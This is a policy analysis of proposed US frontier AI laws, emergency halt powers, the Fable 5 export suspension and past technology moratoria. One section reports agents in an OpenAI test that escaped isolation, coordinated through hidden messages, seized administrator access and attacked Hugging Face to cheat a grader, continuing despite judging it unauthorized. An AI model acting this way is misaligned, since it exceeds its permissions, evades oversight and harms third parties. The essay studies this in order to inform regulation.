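The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers, but not models, to be licensed. A verifier would need adequate methods and would have to be independent of the AI industry. A developer would only have to register, which means naming its owners and contacts and paying a fee. The registration section gives the under secretary no power to reject a developer for having a dangerous model.

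Each very large developer would hire a verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and the under secretary on whether the developer's safeguards were acceptable, including those for models the developer used only internally. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done, or intended to do, about any recommended corrections. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would also have to report that within seven days.

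The bill does much less if the developer refuses to make the corrections. A developer that failed to hire a verifier, grant access or file its reports could pay up to $1 million a day, but the list of violations does not include rejecting a verifier's advice. The public could read a redacted report, and future regulations might make some corrections mandatory. Otherwise, the main recourse is for models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the verifier has 72 hours to refer to the secretary of commerce, who can consider an emergency order.

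Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this approach to verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have tools for closing such gaps earlier. Sexton, who writes for the think tank Third Way, goes further and wants someone to decide before each release whether to block the model. The FRONTIER Act does not require that decision, so the burden of stopping a model stays with the government. According to Khan, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed a test.

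### Who can say that benefits outweigh a catastrophe?

The bill's test is whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the benchmark for verifiers. This test resembles the FDA's test for drugs more than the NRC's test for reactors, but the FDA's job is easier in two ways. First, the FDA compares a drug's benefits and risks for a stated use, with trials that measure both, while a general-purpose model has countless uses. Second, most of a drug's risk falls on patients who might benefit from it and can refuse it, while the victims of an epidemic that a model helped cause may never have used the model.

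Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills a million people. That is an expected 100 deaths a year. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the expected loss is $1.3 billion and the model easily passes a cost-benefit test. It would still pass if the chance were 1 in 300, with an expected loss of about $43 billion. But no regulator would find that a reactor with a 1 in 300 yearly chance of killing a million people gave the public adequate protection, however much electricity it produced.

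The bill does not prescribe a formula, so one licensed verifier could reject this arithmetic and give extra weight to very large disasters, while another could accept it. Whether a model was acceptable would then depend on which verifier the developer hired. The under secretary could reduce this problem by setting common rules for valuing deaths and handling uncertainty, since the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments.

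The bill also counts benefits more generously than risks. Like SB 53, it excludes harm from information that is already public, but it does not say that a verifier should subtract benefits people could get elsewhere. If a rival's safer model would deliver $48 billion of the $50 billion in benefits, releasing this model adds only $2 billion. By the same arithmetic, the model would then fail if the chance of harm were above about 1 in 6,500.

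To help compare risks and benefits, security researchers can test the safeguards, biologists can estimate what an attacker would still need, and economists can roughly forecast the benefits, though the developer will hold much of the data and has an interest in a high figure. Someone must still decide whether strangers should bear a risk so that customers can benefit. Congress could keep more of that decision for itself by borrowing from nuclear law and setting a maximum risk that no benefit can excuse, then letting verifiers weigh benefits when the risk is below that limit.

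### Objections to licensing

Critics doubt that regulators have a measurable standard for granting licenses. Khan notes that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and that OpenAI's proposal attaches legal duties to "severe risk" without defining it. The computing thresholds used to choose which models to regulate are also rough, and Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for them. No model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ operations when President Biden's 2023 order adopted that figure, but Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

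Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation replies that the FRONTIER Act licenses verifiers and leaves technical standards out of the statute to avoid freezing the rules. Verifiers can improve their methods, and the under secretary must revoke a license if the methods become obsolete. This answers the worry about frozen rules but doesn't explain how the under secretary will recognize an adequate method, and the bill allows only 180 days to write the licensing rules.

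Another objection is that the industry will capture its overseers. Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and Sexton warns that badly designed verification could become a rubber stamp. King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. But a developer might also prefer a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

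The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this remedy. It requires verifiers to disclose their funding, and the under secretary can order extra assessments to check their findings. But developers still hire the verifiers, and the act protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main penalty a careless verifier faces is therefore revocation, which may come only after people are hurt. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, though the government would first have to hire people with the right skills.

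Government assessors may favor some companies for political reasons. The Cato Institute (2026) predicts that an FDA for AI would punish companies out of favor with the government, and thinks the risk is especially high for a product that can create expressive content. China's test for "core socialist values" shows how a safety review can control speech. In the United States, Sexton points to the export-control directive of June 12, 2026, which effectively suspended access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide after another company reported a way around its safeguards. He writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently. The government later lifted the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 without explaining what had made it safe.

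Supporters of licensing draw the opposite conclusion from the same episode. The Center for American Progress agrees with Cato that the government already licenses models in practice. If so, a statute would at least give a company written criteria, a record and a court to appeal to. I expect those protections to help only as far as the criteria are specific. An official who may refuse any model with "unreasonable" risks can find a respectable reason to refuse a disfavored company's model.

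Licensing may also protect the companies that already lead. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier, and says the effect depends on where the threshold lies and who pays. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem by reserving full verification for developers that exceed its highest thresholds for both revenue and AI spending. But King points out that a research venture could escape full verification by spending well over $10 billion before it earned anything. He would apply the requirement to developers that exceed either threshold, which would close the gap but bring some new competitors under the heaviest duties.

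Some opponents of licensing would regulate the uses of AI instead, to spare developers a burdensome system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) answers that rules on use can be just as onerous, and often more so. Such rules would also do little about a model that escapes control before anyone has put it to use.

Drug licensing best illustrates how licenses can delay useful products. In June 2026 the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. Officials can expect blame for approving a harmful product but seldom hear from the people a delayed one would have helped. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a model could be superseded before even a one-year review ended. Sexton's answer is to run evaluations throughout development and give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, which would let a regulator learn from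 limited use before deciding on a wider release.

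## What evidence justifies an emergency halt?

A license review can take a year or more. Officials can't wait that long if a product already in use may be about to kill people, so legislatures let some of them halt an activity before finishing the investigation. Because the investigation is unfinished, the order should last only a short time, and the company should get a quick chance to contest it.

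A short halt can be justified by weaker evidence than a long one. Suppose officials suspect a flaw in a model that, if real, would soon cause a $10 billion disaster, and that halting the model for 45 days would cost its developer and users $500 million. The halt is worth the cost if the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 5 percent. If officials had to keep the order in force for a year whatever they learned, it would cost about $4 billion, and the chance would have to exceed about 40 percent.

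Federal contracting law similarly lets an agency suspend a company from new contracts on "adequate evidence" of misconduct, which courts have compared to the probable cause that justifies an arrest. To exclude the company for a fixed term, usually up to three years, the agency generally has to show that the misconduct more likely than not occurred.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. That December, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysts estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

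China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA at first saw no basis for doing the same, but it grounded the aircraft on March 13, after wreckage and satellite data showed similarities between the two crashes that suggested a possible shared cause. The FAA could legally have acted on less evidence, because it can issue an order immediately, without notice, when its administrator "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" and requires immediate action.

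The order lasted 20 months. By then, the evidence was much stronger than the original suspicion, because investigators had shown that one faulty sensor could cause software to push the plane's nose down. But the order had no end date or other provision that would have ended it if investigators had found no fault.

### Grave danger at work

OSHA can issue an emergency standard without first taking public comments, but is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. To issue one, the agency must find that workers face "grave danger" and that the standard is necessary. The danger must be greater than the "significant risk" required for an ordinary OSHA rule, although the agency has less time to document it.

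In 1983 OSHA issued an emergency limit on asbestos, estimating that six months of lower exposure would save 80 lives. The Fifth Circuit rejected the limit the next year. It accepted that 80 deaths could be a grave danger, but thought the estimate too uncertain for a rule that the public had not had a chance to criticize. OSHA also had not shown why it couldn't get much of the same benefit by enforcing its existing rules.

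The vaccine-or-test rule that the Supreme Court blocked in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) was an emergency standard too. OSHA estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The Court ruled on the agency's authority and did not decide whether the danger was grave, but it noted that OSHA had issued only nine emergency standards before the pandemic. Courts had heard challenges to six of them and upheld only one in full.

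### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to every developer that has started training a model above the bill's computing threshold, not only the very large ones that must hire verifiers.

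The secretary would begin with a preliminary determination that the risk exists, which would not require a technical assessment. Normally the developer would get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem. If the risk was too imminent for that, the secretary could act at once but would have to explain why in writing and, promptly afterwards, offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

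The resulting provisional order would last at most 45 days. It would have to identify the model, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any correction that would remove the risk. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

To continue the halt, the secretary would have to make a written finding, with its factual basis and main reasons, and issue a final order. If the secretary had published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment applying them would have to accompany the finding. This requirement is sensible, but it gives the secretary an incentive not to publish methods, since no assessment would be required without them.

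A final order would end after 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. A halt as long as the MAX grounding would take a final order and six renewals. The secretary would also have to lift an order once the developer met its conditions or the risk had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

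### Who has to prove what

Subsection (j) would put the burden of proof on the government. A developer could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, a phrase the bill does not define. If courts gave it the meaning it has in contracting law, the secretary could win without showing that the risk was more likely than not to exist.

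The secretary would also choose who conducts the hearing, so the official who issued the order would in effect judge it. Under subsection (k), courts could hear constitutional claims but could not review the evidence for a provisional order until a final order had replaced it. If a provisional order expired without a final order, a judge might never examine that evidence.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspended it. The burden would effectively have moved to the developer, which would have to show that the order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful to have it overturned.

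Forty-five days is a long time to bar court review when developers replace their models every few months. Congress could let a court check within a week whether the secretary has any substantial evidence. That would stop an order based on a rumor or a grudge without making the government finish its investigation first.

### What has to be imminent?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the risk must be imminent but the harm need not be. Suppose a released model could help a group build a biological weapon, but the work would take two years. The risk would exist from the day the group could use the model, so under the bill's wording the secretary could act that day, even though the deaths would be two years away.

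Workplace law uses a narrower test. An OSHA inspector who wants a court to stop dangerous work must point to a danger that could be expected to kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before normal enforcement could remove it. A test like that would be dangerous for AI if intervention only worked long before the harm. But the bill's definition is much broader, because nearly any model that poses a catastrophic risk poses it now. The main limit on the secretary's power would then be the requirement that the risk be "foreseeable and material", and the bill gives no probability for "material" either.

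Section 8's emergency test also leaves out benefits, whereas a verifier would ask whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a model is worth $50 billion a year and has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of contributing to a million deaths. Halting it for 45 days would give up about $6 billion in benefits to avoid an expected loss of about $160 million. The secretary could still order the halt, but section 8 never requires one, and a sensible secretary would want a sign that the danger had grown.

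### A different trigger

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give the secretary of homeland security a shutdown power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office.

Under this bill, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no damage, such as when a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. These events are easier to prove than a probability of harm. But if a model follows a user's instructions to help prepare an epidemic, there may be no covered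 incident until people start dying.

An order under the Kill Switch Act would have to be proportionate, but the bill sets no end date for it. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and five days without a reply would count as a refusal. It could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order without waiting for a final order, which section 8 would require. A company would therefore reach a judge sooner under the Kill Switch Act but be better protected from an indefinite halt under the FRONTIER Act.

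### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' full ability to exploit software flaws, so it had switched off some safeguards. The models broke out of their isolated test computers and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release carried out most of the attack, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Its agents had been leaving each other messages in a shared software store since May. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged their movement through the network, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the store. They took it offline and restarted the tests two days later, but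 the agents were back on the internet by July 8.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19 and on July 20 connected it to the break-in. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

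*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who spent six days at OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, but the investigators list a scope that starts on June 26. In either case, the period they examined ended before the agents' final week of activity inside OpenAI.

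The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it.

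### Would section 8 have allowed a halt?

If section 8 had been law on July 20, several of its conditions would have been easy to meet. The bill covers internal use and, unlike the Kill Switch Act, has no exception for testing. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and had evaded their developer's control, both of which the bill lists. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably exceeded the computing threshold.

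The size of the possible harm is the difficult part. The secretary would have had to find a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The known harm was far below that threshold, since no one is known to have been hurt and the agents took a limited amount of private data and code.

However, the test concerns what might have happened, and an attack through a software supplier can do great damage. In 2017 Russian military hackers corrupted an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the malware spread to companies worldwide. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Since many developers download models and data from Hugging Face, the secretary could have argued that agents with administrator-level access there might have started a similar attack.

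The agents' aim counts against this argument, because finding the answers to a test does not require spreading malware. But that aim is only partly reassuring. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", yet the attack continued. The agents had also knocked out OpenAI's software store by overusing it, which shows that they could do serious damage without intending to.

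I think this would have been enough for a provisional order on July 20, when nobody yet knew everything the agents had reached. The order could have been narrow, for example barring OpenAI from running the research model in cyber tests until outside experts confirmed it was isolated. A final order would have been much harder to justify because OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the model's weights. The secretary would have needed evidence that a material risk of a billion-dollar incident remained.

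The best time for a halt was between June 27 and July 8, before the agents reached Hugging Face. But only OpenAI had the evidence then, and the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not understand what the message board meant. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control, but staff who saw no need to stop the test might not have reported one.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered this case. It excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could reply that a test ends when agents attack a real company, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could also point out that the bill applies to companies that make "such technology" available to others, and that OpenAI never offered the research model to anyone.

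### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including those inside the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department withdrew the controls on June 30 and access returned on July 1.

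The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs an export license. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such letters take effect without public comment and that officials had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. He calls the department's letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

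The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied to all foreign nationals. It also cited a law allowing interim controls on emerging technologies. The regulations restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but a customer who types a question into a chatbot never sees the model's weights or code. The department could respond that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. A company sued over the letter on June 23. The department withdrew the letter a week later, so the court may never rule on its legality.

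The government at first published neither the letter nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's side. He described a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work, and claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

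Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that the same standard would stop almost every new frontier model, since nobody can make safeguards perfect. It also supported letting the government block unsafe models under a fair statutory process.

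If Anthropic's description is right, the evidence would not have met section 8, because a few minor, known flaws do not create a material risk of a billion-dollar incident, but it might have if Sacks is right. Anthropic's point about other models would carry only limited weight under the bill, because the exception for public information does not cover information available only from another foundation model. Without that limit, any developer could excuse a dangerous capability by pointing out that rival models have it too.

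The reasons for lifting the controls were also brief. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In his letter, he credited steps that Anthropic had taken with the government (Asokan, 2026, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*). Anthropic (2026) wrote that one of these steps was a new filter that blocks the reported technique.

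Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the administration for bypassing the voluntary review it had set up ten days earlier in Executive Order 14409. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and remedies short of a shutdown. Restricting the disputed cyber functions would have been more proportionate, and the European Commission can already order such restrictions.

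### Reviewing a claim of national security

Courts are most reluctant to second-guess the executive's judgment about a threat. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a security clearance, the Supreme Court said judges traditionally defer in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress mostly chose less review for export controls, and the export-control statute exempts these decisions from the usual court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A court could still decide whether the Fable letter exceeded the department's powers or violated the Constitution, but would have little room to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

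Judges are more willing to insist on fair procedure. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic could have demanded a similar opportunity.

Courts can reject a national security claim for lack of evidence when ordinary review is available. In January 2021 the Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. A federal judge blocked the designation that March because these facts did not amount to substantial evidence.

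Section 8 would bring emergency halts under ordinary review, at least once there was a final order. Subsection (l) would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an action that bypassed it. But subsection (l) covers only actions taken wholly or substantially because of such a risk. An official who called the danger serious but not catastrophic, or cited military intelligence instead, could argue that export controls were still available. The Fable letter cited military-intelligence rules, so if Section 8 had been in force, a court would have had to decide whether that was the real reason.

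## What have moratoria rested on, and how did they end?

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 or 90 days unless the secretary of commerce justified a new one. A moratorium on a whole technology usually lasts longer, and whoever imposes it has to choose what will end it. That can be a date, an event such as the adoption of new rules, or a finding, such as a conclusion that the technology is safe.

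A moratorium that ends on a set date may lapse before anyone has answered the question that prompted it, or may need repeated extensions. If it ends with a specified event, that event can happen without answering the question, or fail to happen for reasons unrelated to the risk. Requiring a finding ties the end to the evidence, but the moratorium becomes a ban if nobody can obtain that evidence.

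| Pause | Who imposed it | Evidence at the start | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists, on themselves | No known accident, but unpredictable organisms | Better knowledge of the hazard, or adequate containment | Agreement on containment in 1975 |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, 1976 | City council | The same uncertainty | A date, three months away | An ordinance after about seven months |
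| Nuclear plants in California, 1976 | State legislature | No permanent site for waste | A finding that a disposal technology exists | No finding yet |
| Saccharin, 1977 (a pause on a ban) | Congress | Bladder tumors in rats | A date, 18 months away | Repeated extensions |
| Genetically modified crops, 1999 | Five European governments | Public distrust, despite favorable scientific opinions | Rules on labeling and tracing | Approvals resumed in 2004 |
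| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | White House | Lapses at federal laboratories | A new federal policy | A new policy in 2017 |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that on July 26, 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria a resistance gene of a type they did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy. Nobody had fallen ill, but the group argued, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that the new DNA might be infectious and that its properties "cannot be completely predicted in advance".

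Under the letter's terms, the pause could end once scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods to keep the organisms from spreading. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and chose the second option. They still did not know how dangerous the experiments were, but they agreed to match the strictness of containment to their best guess of the danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976, with four laboratory levels from P1 to P4. Some of the best evidence about the hazard came only in 1979, when NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus largely failed to infect mice.

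Nobody could have enforced the scientists' pause, just as nobody can enforce AI developers' own pauses today. But few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of those depended on NIH money.

The scientists had not consulted the people who lived near their laboratories. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a densely populated city. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, liked to pick fights with the university, and he held the first hearing on the day the NIH guidelines appeared. On July 7, 1976, the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account by an activist group of scientists, describes the moratorium as covering only experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, although later accounts extend it to all recombinant DNA work.

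The council also set up a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, the board met for five months and cross-examined experts from both sides. This was close to the procedure Weinberg had recommended for questions science cannot answer, except that the judges were mostly laypeople.

The council unanimously extended the three-month moratorium by another three months, partly because it wanted to see a federal environmental impact statement first, as Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*. When the board reported in January 1977, Vellucci asked for another 90 days and got 30, according to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*. In February the council rejected his proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's recommendations. The vote to adopt them was unanimous,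 with even Vellucci supporting the final ordinance, The Harvard Crimson reported. The council acted before the NIH finished the impact statement that October, although waiting for it had helped justify the first extension.

Scheffler (2025) writes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the board wanted recombinant DNA research proven safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". No evidence available in 1977 could have met that standard if it were taken literally. The board reduced its doubts by adding precautions. It allowed P3 experiments if researchers used a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory, and the ordinance prohibited P4 work. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, thought the board's requirements for P3 laboratories would have been safe enough for P4 experiments.

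The pause had little effect on Harvard because its new laboratories were not ready, but MIT had some that were. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry. Biogen chose the city in 1980 even though its rules were stricter than elsewhere, because, as one executive put it, "the battle […] has been fought". Neighboring Somerville had no rules, and when another company proposed a laboratory there, residents objected and the city seemed ready to consider prohibiting the research. Scheffler concludes that local regulation helped the industry by letting companies predict how they would be treated. That seems right for Cambridge, but Biogen also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT. A city without such universities might have lost the company.

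### Saccharin and the renewable date

In 1977 Congress stopped the FDA from banning saccharin until a set date. The FDA had announced in March that it would ban the sweetener, after a Canadian study found bladder tumors in rats whose diet was 5 percent saccharin, far more than people consume. The Delaney clause, a 1958 law, forbade the FDA to approve any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, and did not let it consider whether the risk to people was small enough to accept.

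Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and many dieters and people with diabetes protested. That November Congress suspended for 18 months the FDA's power to ban it, required a warning label and ordered more research. In effect, Congress accepted the finding about rats but took back the decision about acceptable risk, which its 1958 law had settled in advance.

After 18 months, the research had not settled how dangerous saccharin was to people, and Congress kept extending the suspension into the 1990s. Scientists eventually found that the tumors arose through a process in rats' urine that does not seem to occur in humans. In 2000 the federal government took saccharin off its list of likely carcinogens, and Congress repealed the warning label.

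The saccharin extensions turned out well, but Congress could not have known they would. If saccharin had been a potent human carcinogen, the same short extensions would have kept it on sale for two decades without a vote to approve it permanently. An end date forces a new vote, but legislators can keep voting the same way if the public likes the current arrangement. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would also have paused regulation until a fixed date.

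### Rules that ended a pause without settling the risk

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the European Union adopted rules on labeling and tracing them. Approvals had already stopped the previous autumn. The EU's scientific committees had found no reason to think many of the crops awaiting approval were dangerous, but Europeans had recently learned that beef could give them a fatal brain disease, after officials had assured them it was safe.

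The EU adopted the labeling rules in 2003 and approved a genetically modified sweet corn in May 2004. Labels let shoppers refuse a modified crop, though they don't make it safer or show whether it is safe. The plan to adopt labeling rules therefore suited a dispute largely about whether people could choose the risk for themselves.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the WTO. In 2006 a panel ruled that the moratorium, under which the EU left applications undecided, had caused "undue delay" in the EU's approval procedures. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could have banned them after a proper risk assessment. An AI licensing agency could create the same kind of moratorium by never ruling on applications, so a licensing statute should set a deadline and let applicants sue when the agency misses it. The statute need not make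 approval automatic when the deadline passes. An automatic approval rule nearly let thalidomide onto the American market.

The new rules did not end the political dispute either. Since 2015, EU law has let member states ban growing an approved crop on grounds such as land use or economic effects, as long as those grounds do not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment. More than half of the member states used this power.

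The American pause on gain-of-function research also ended with new rules. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Researchers usually do such experiments to learn how a virus might evolve. Because the White House was only withholding federal money, it did not have to prove that the experiments were dangerous. It asked privately funded researchers to pause voluntarily.

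Scientists disagreed about the risk. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, calculated that his own work might cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years. His figure was more than 3 million times lower than the low end of theirs, mainly because he judged his laboratory's precautions to be much more effective.

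The government ended the pause in December 2017 after adopting a process for reviewing such experiments one by one before funding them, although nobody had reconciled the estimates. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause until officials replaced the policy, so the 2017 rules had established who would review the experiments but not how much danger was acceptable. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would end once a new federal department was running, could also end without agreement on how much danger is acceptable.

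### California's wait for a finding

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste existed and had federal approval. The legislature acted days before voters rejected a stricter statewide initiative.

Federal law reserved the regulation of radiation hazards to the federal government, so a state ban based on safety would have been invalid. California defended its moratorium on new nuclear plants on economic grounds instead. It argued that without somewhere to put the waste, reactors might have to shut down early, and customers would have to pay for electricity from other sources. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted this reason and declined to look for the legislators' true motives.

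Less than two months later, in *Baltimore Gas*, the Court upheld the NRC's assumption that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. Both cases involved the lack of a permanent storage site. The federal regulator could license a plant despite that lack, while California could refuse to license one because of it. Each had authority over a different question and chose its own default for what to do while no site existed.

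After 50 years the United States still has no permanent site for waste from commercial reactors. The main obstacle has been political. Finland has built a deep repository for its waste. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in 1987 but later stopped funding it after long opposition from Nevada. California made the end of its moratorium depend on a decision that neither the state nor the electricity companies could make. A legislature that wants a pause to be temporary should tie its end to a finding that the people affected can help bring about.

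### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Sanders introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on March 25, six months before the superintelligence bill. S. 4214 would immediately stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including projects already under way. Its definition covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", and sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

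To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass a law that expressly ended it. That law, alone or with others, would have to ensure that the government approved AI products before their release, and that policies prevented AI from displacing workers and shared the industry's wealth with the public. The legislation would also have to ensure that new data centers created union jobs and did not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and that affected communities could reject them.

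Legally, the moratorium would end only when Congress passed a law, so construction would remain illegal until then even if every result on the list had come true. Because one Congress cannot bind the next, a later law could also repeal the moratorium while electricity bills were still rising. In either case, 41 senators could keep the moratorium in place by filibuster, as they can now keep the bill from passing.

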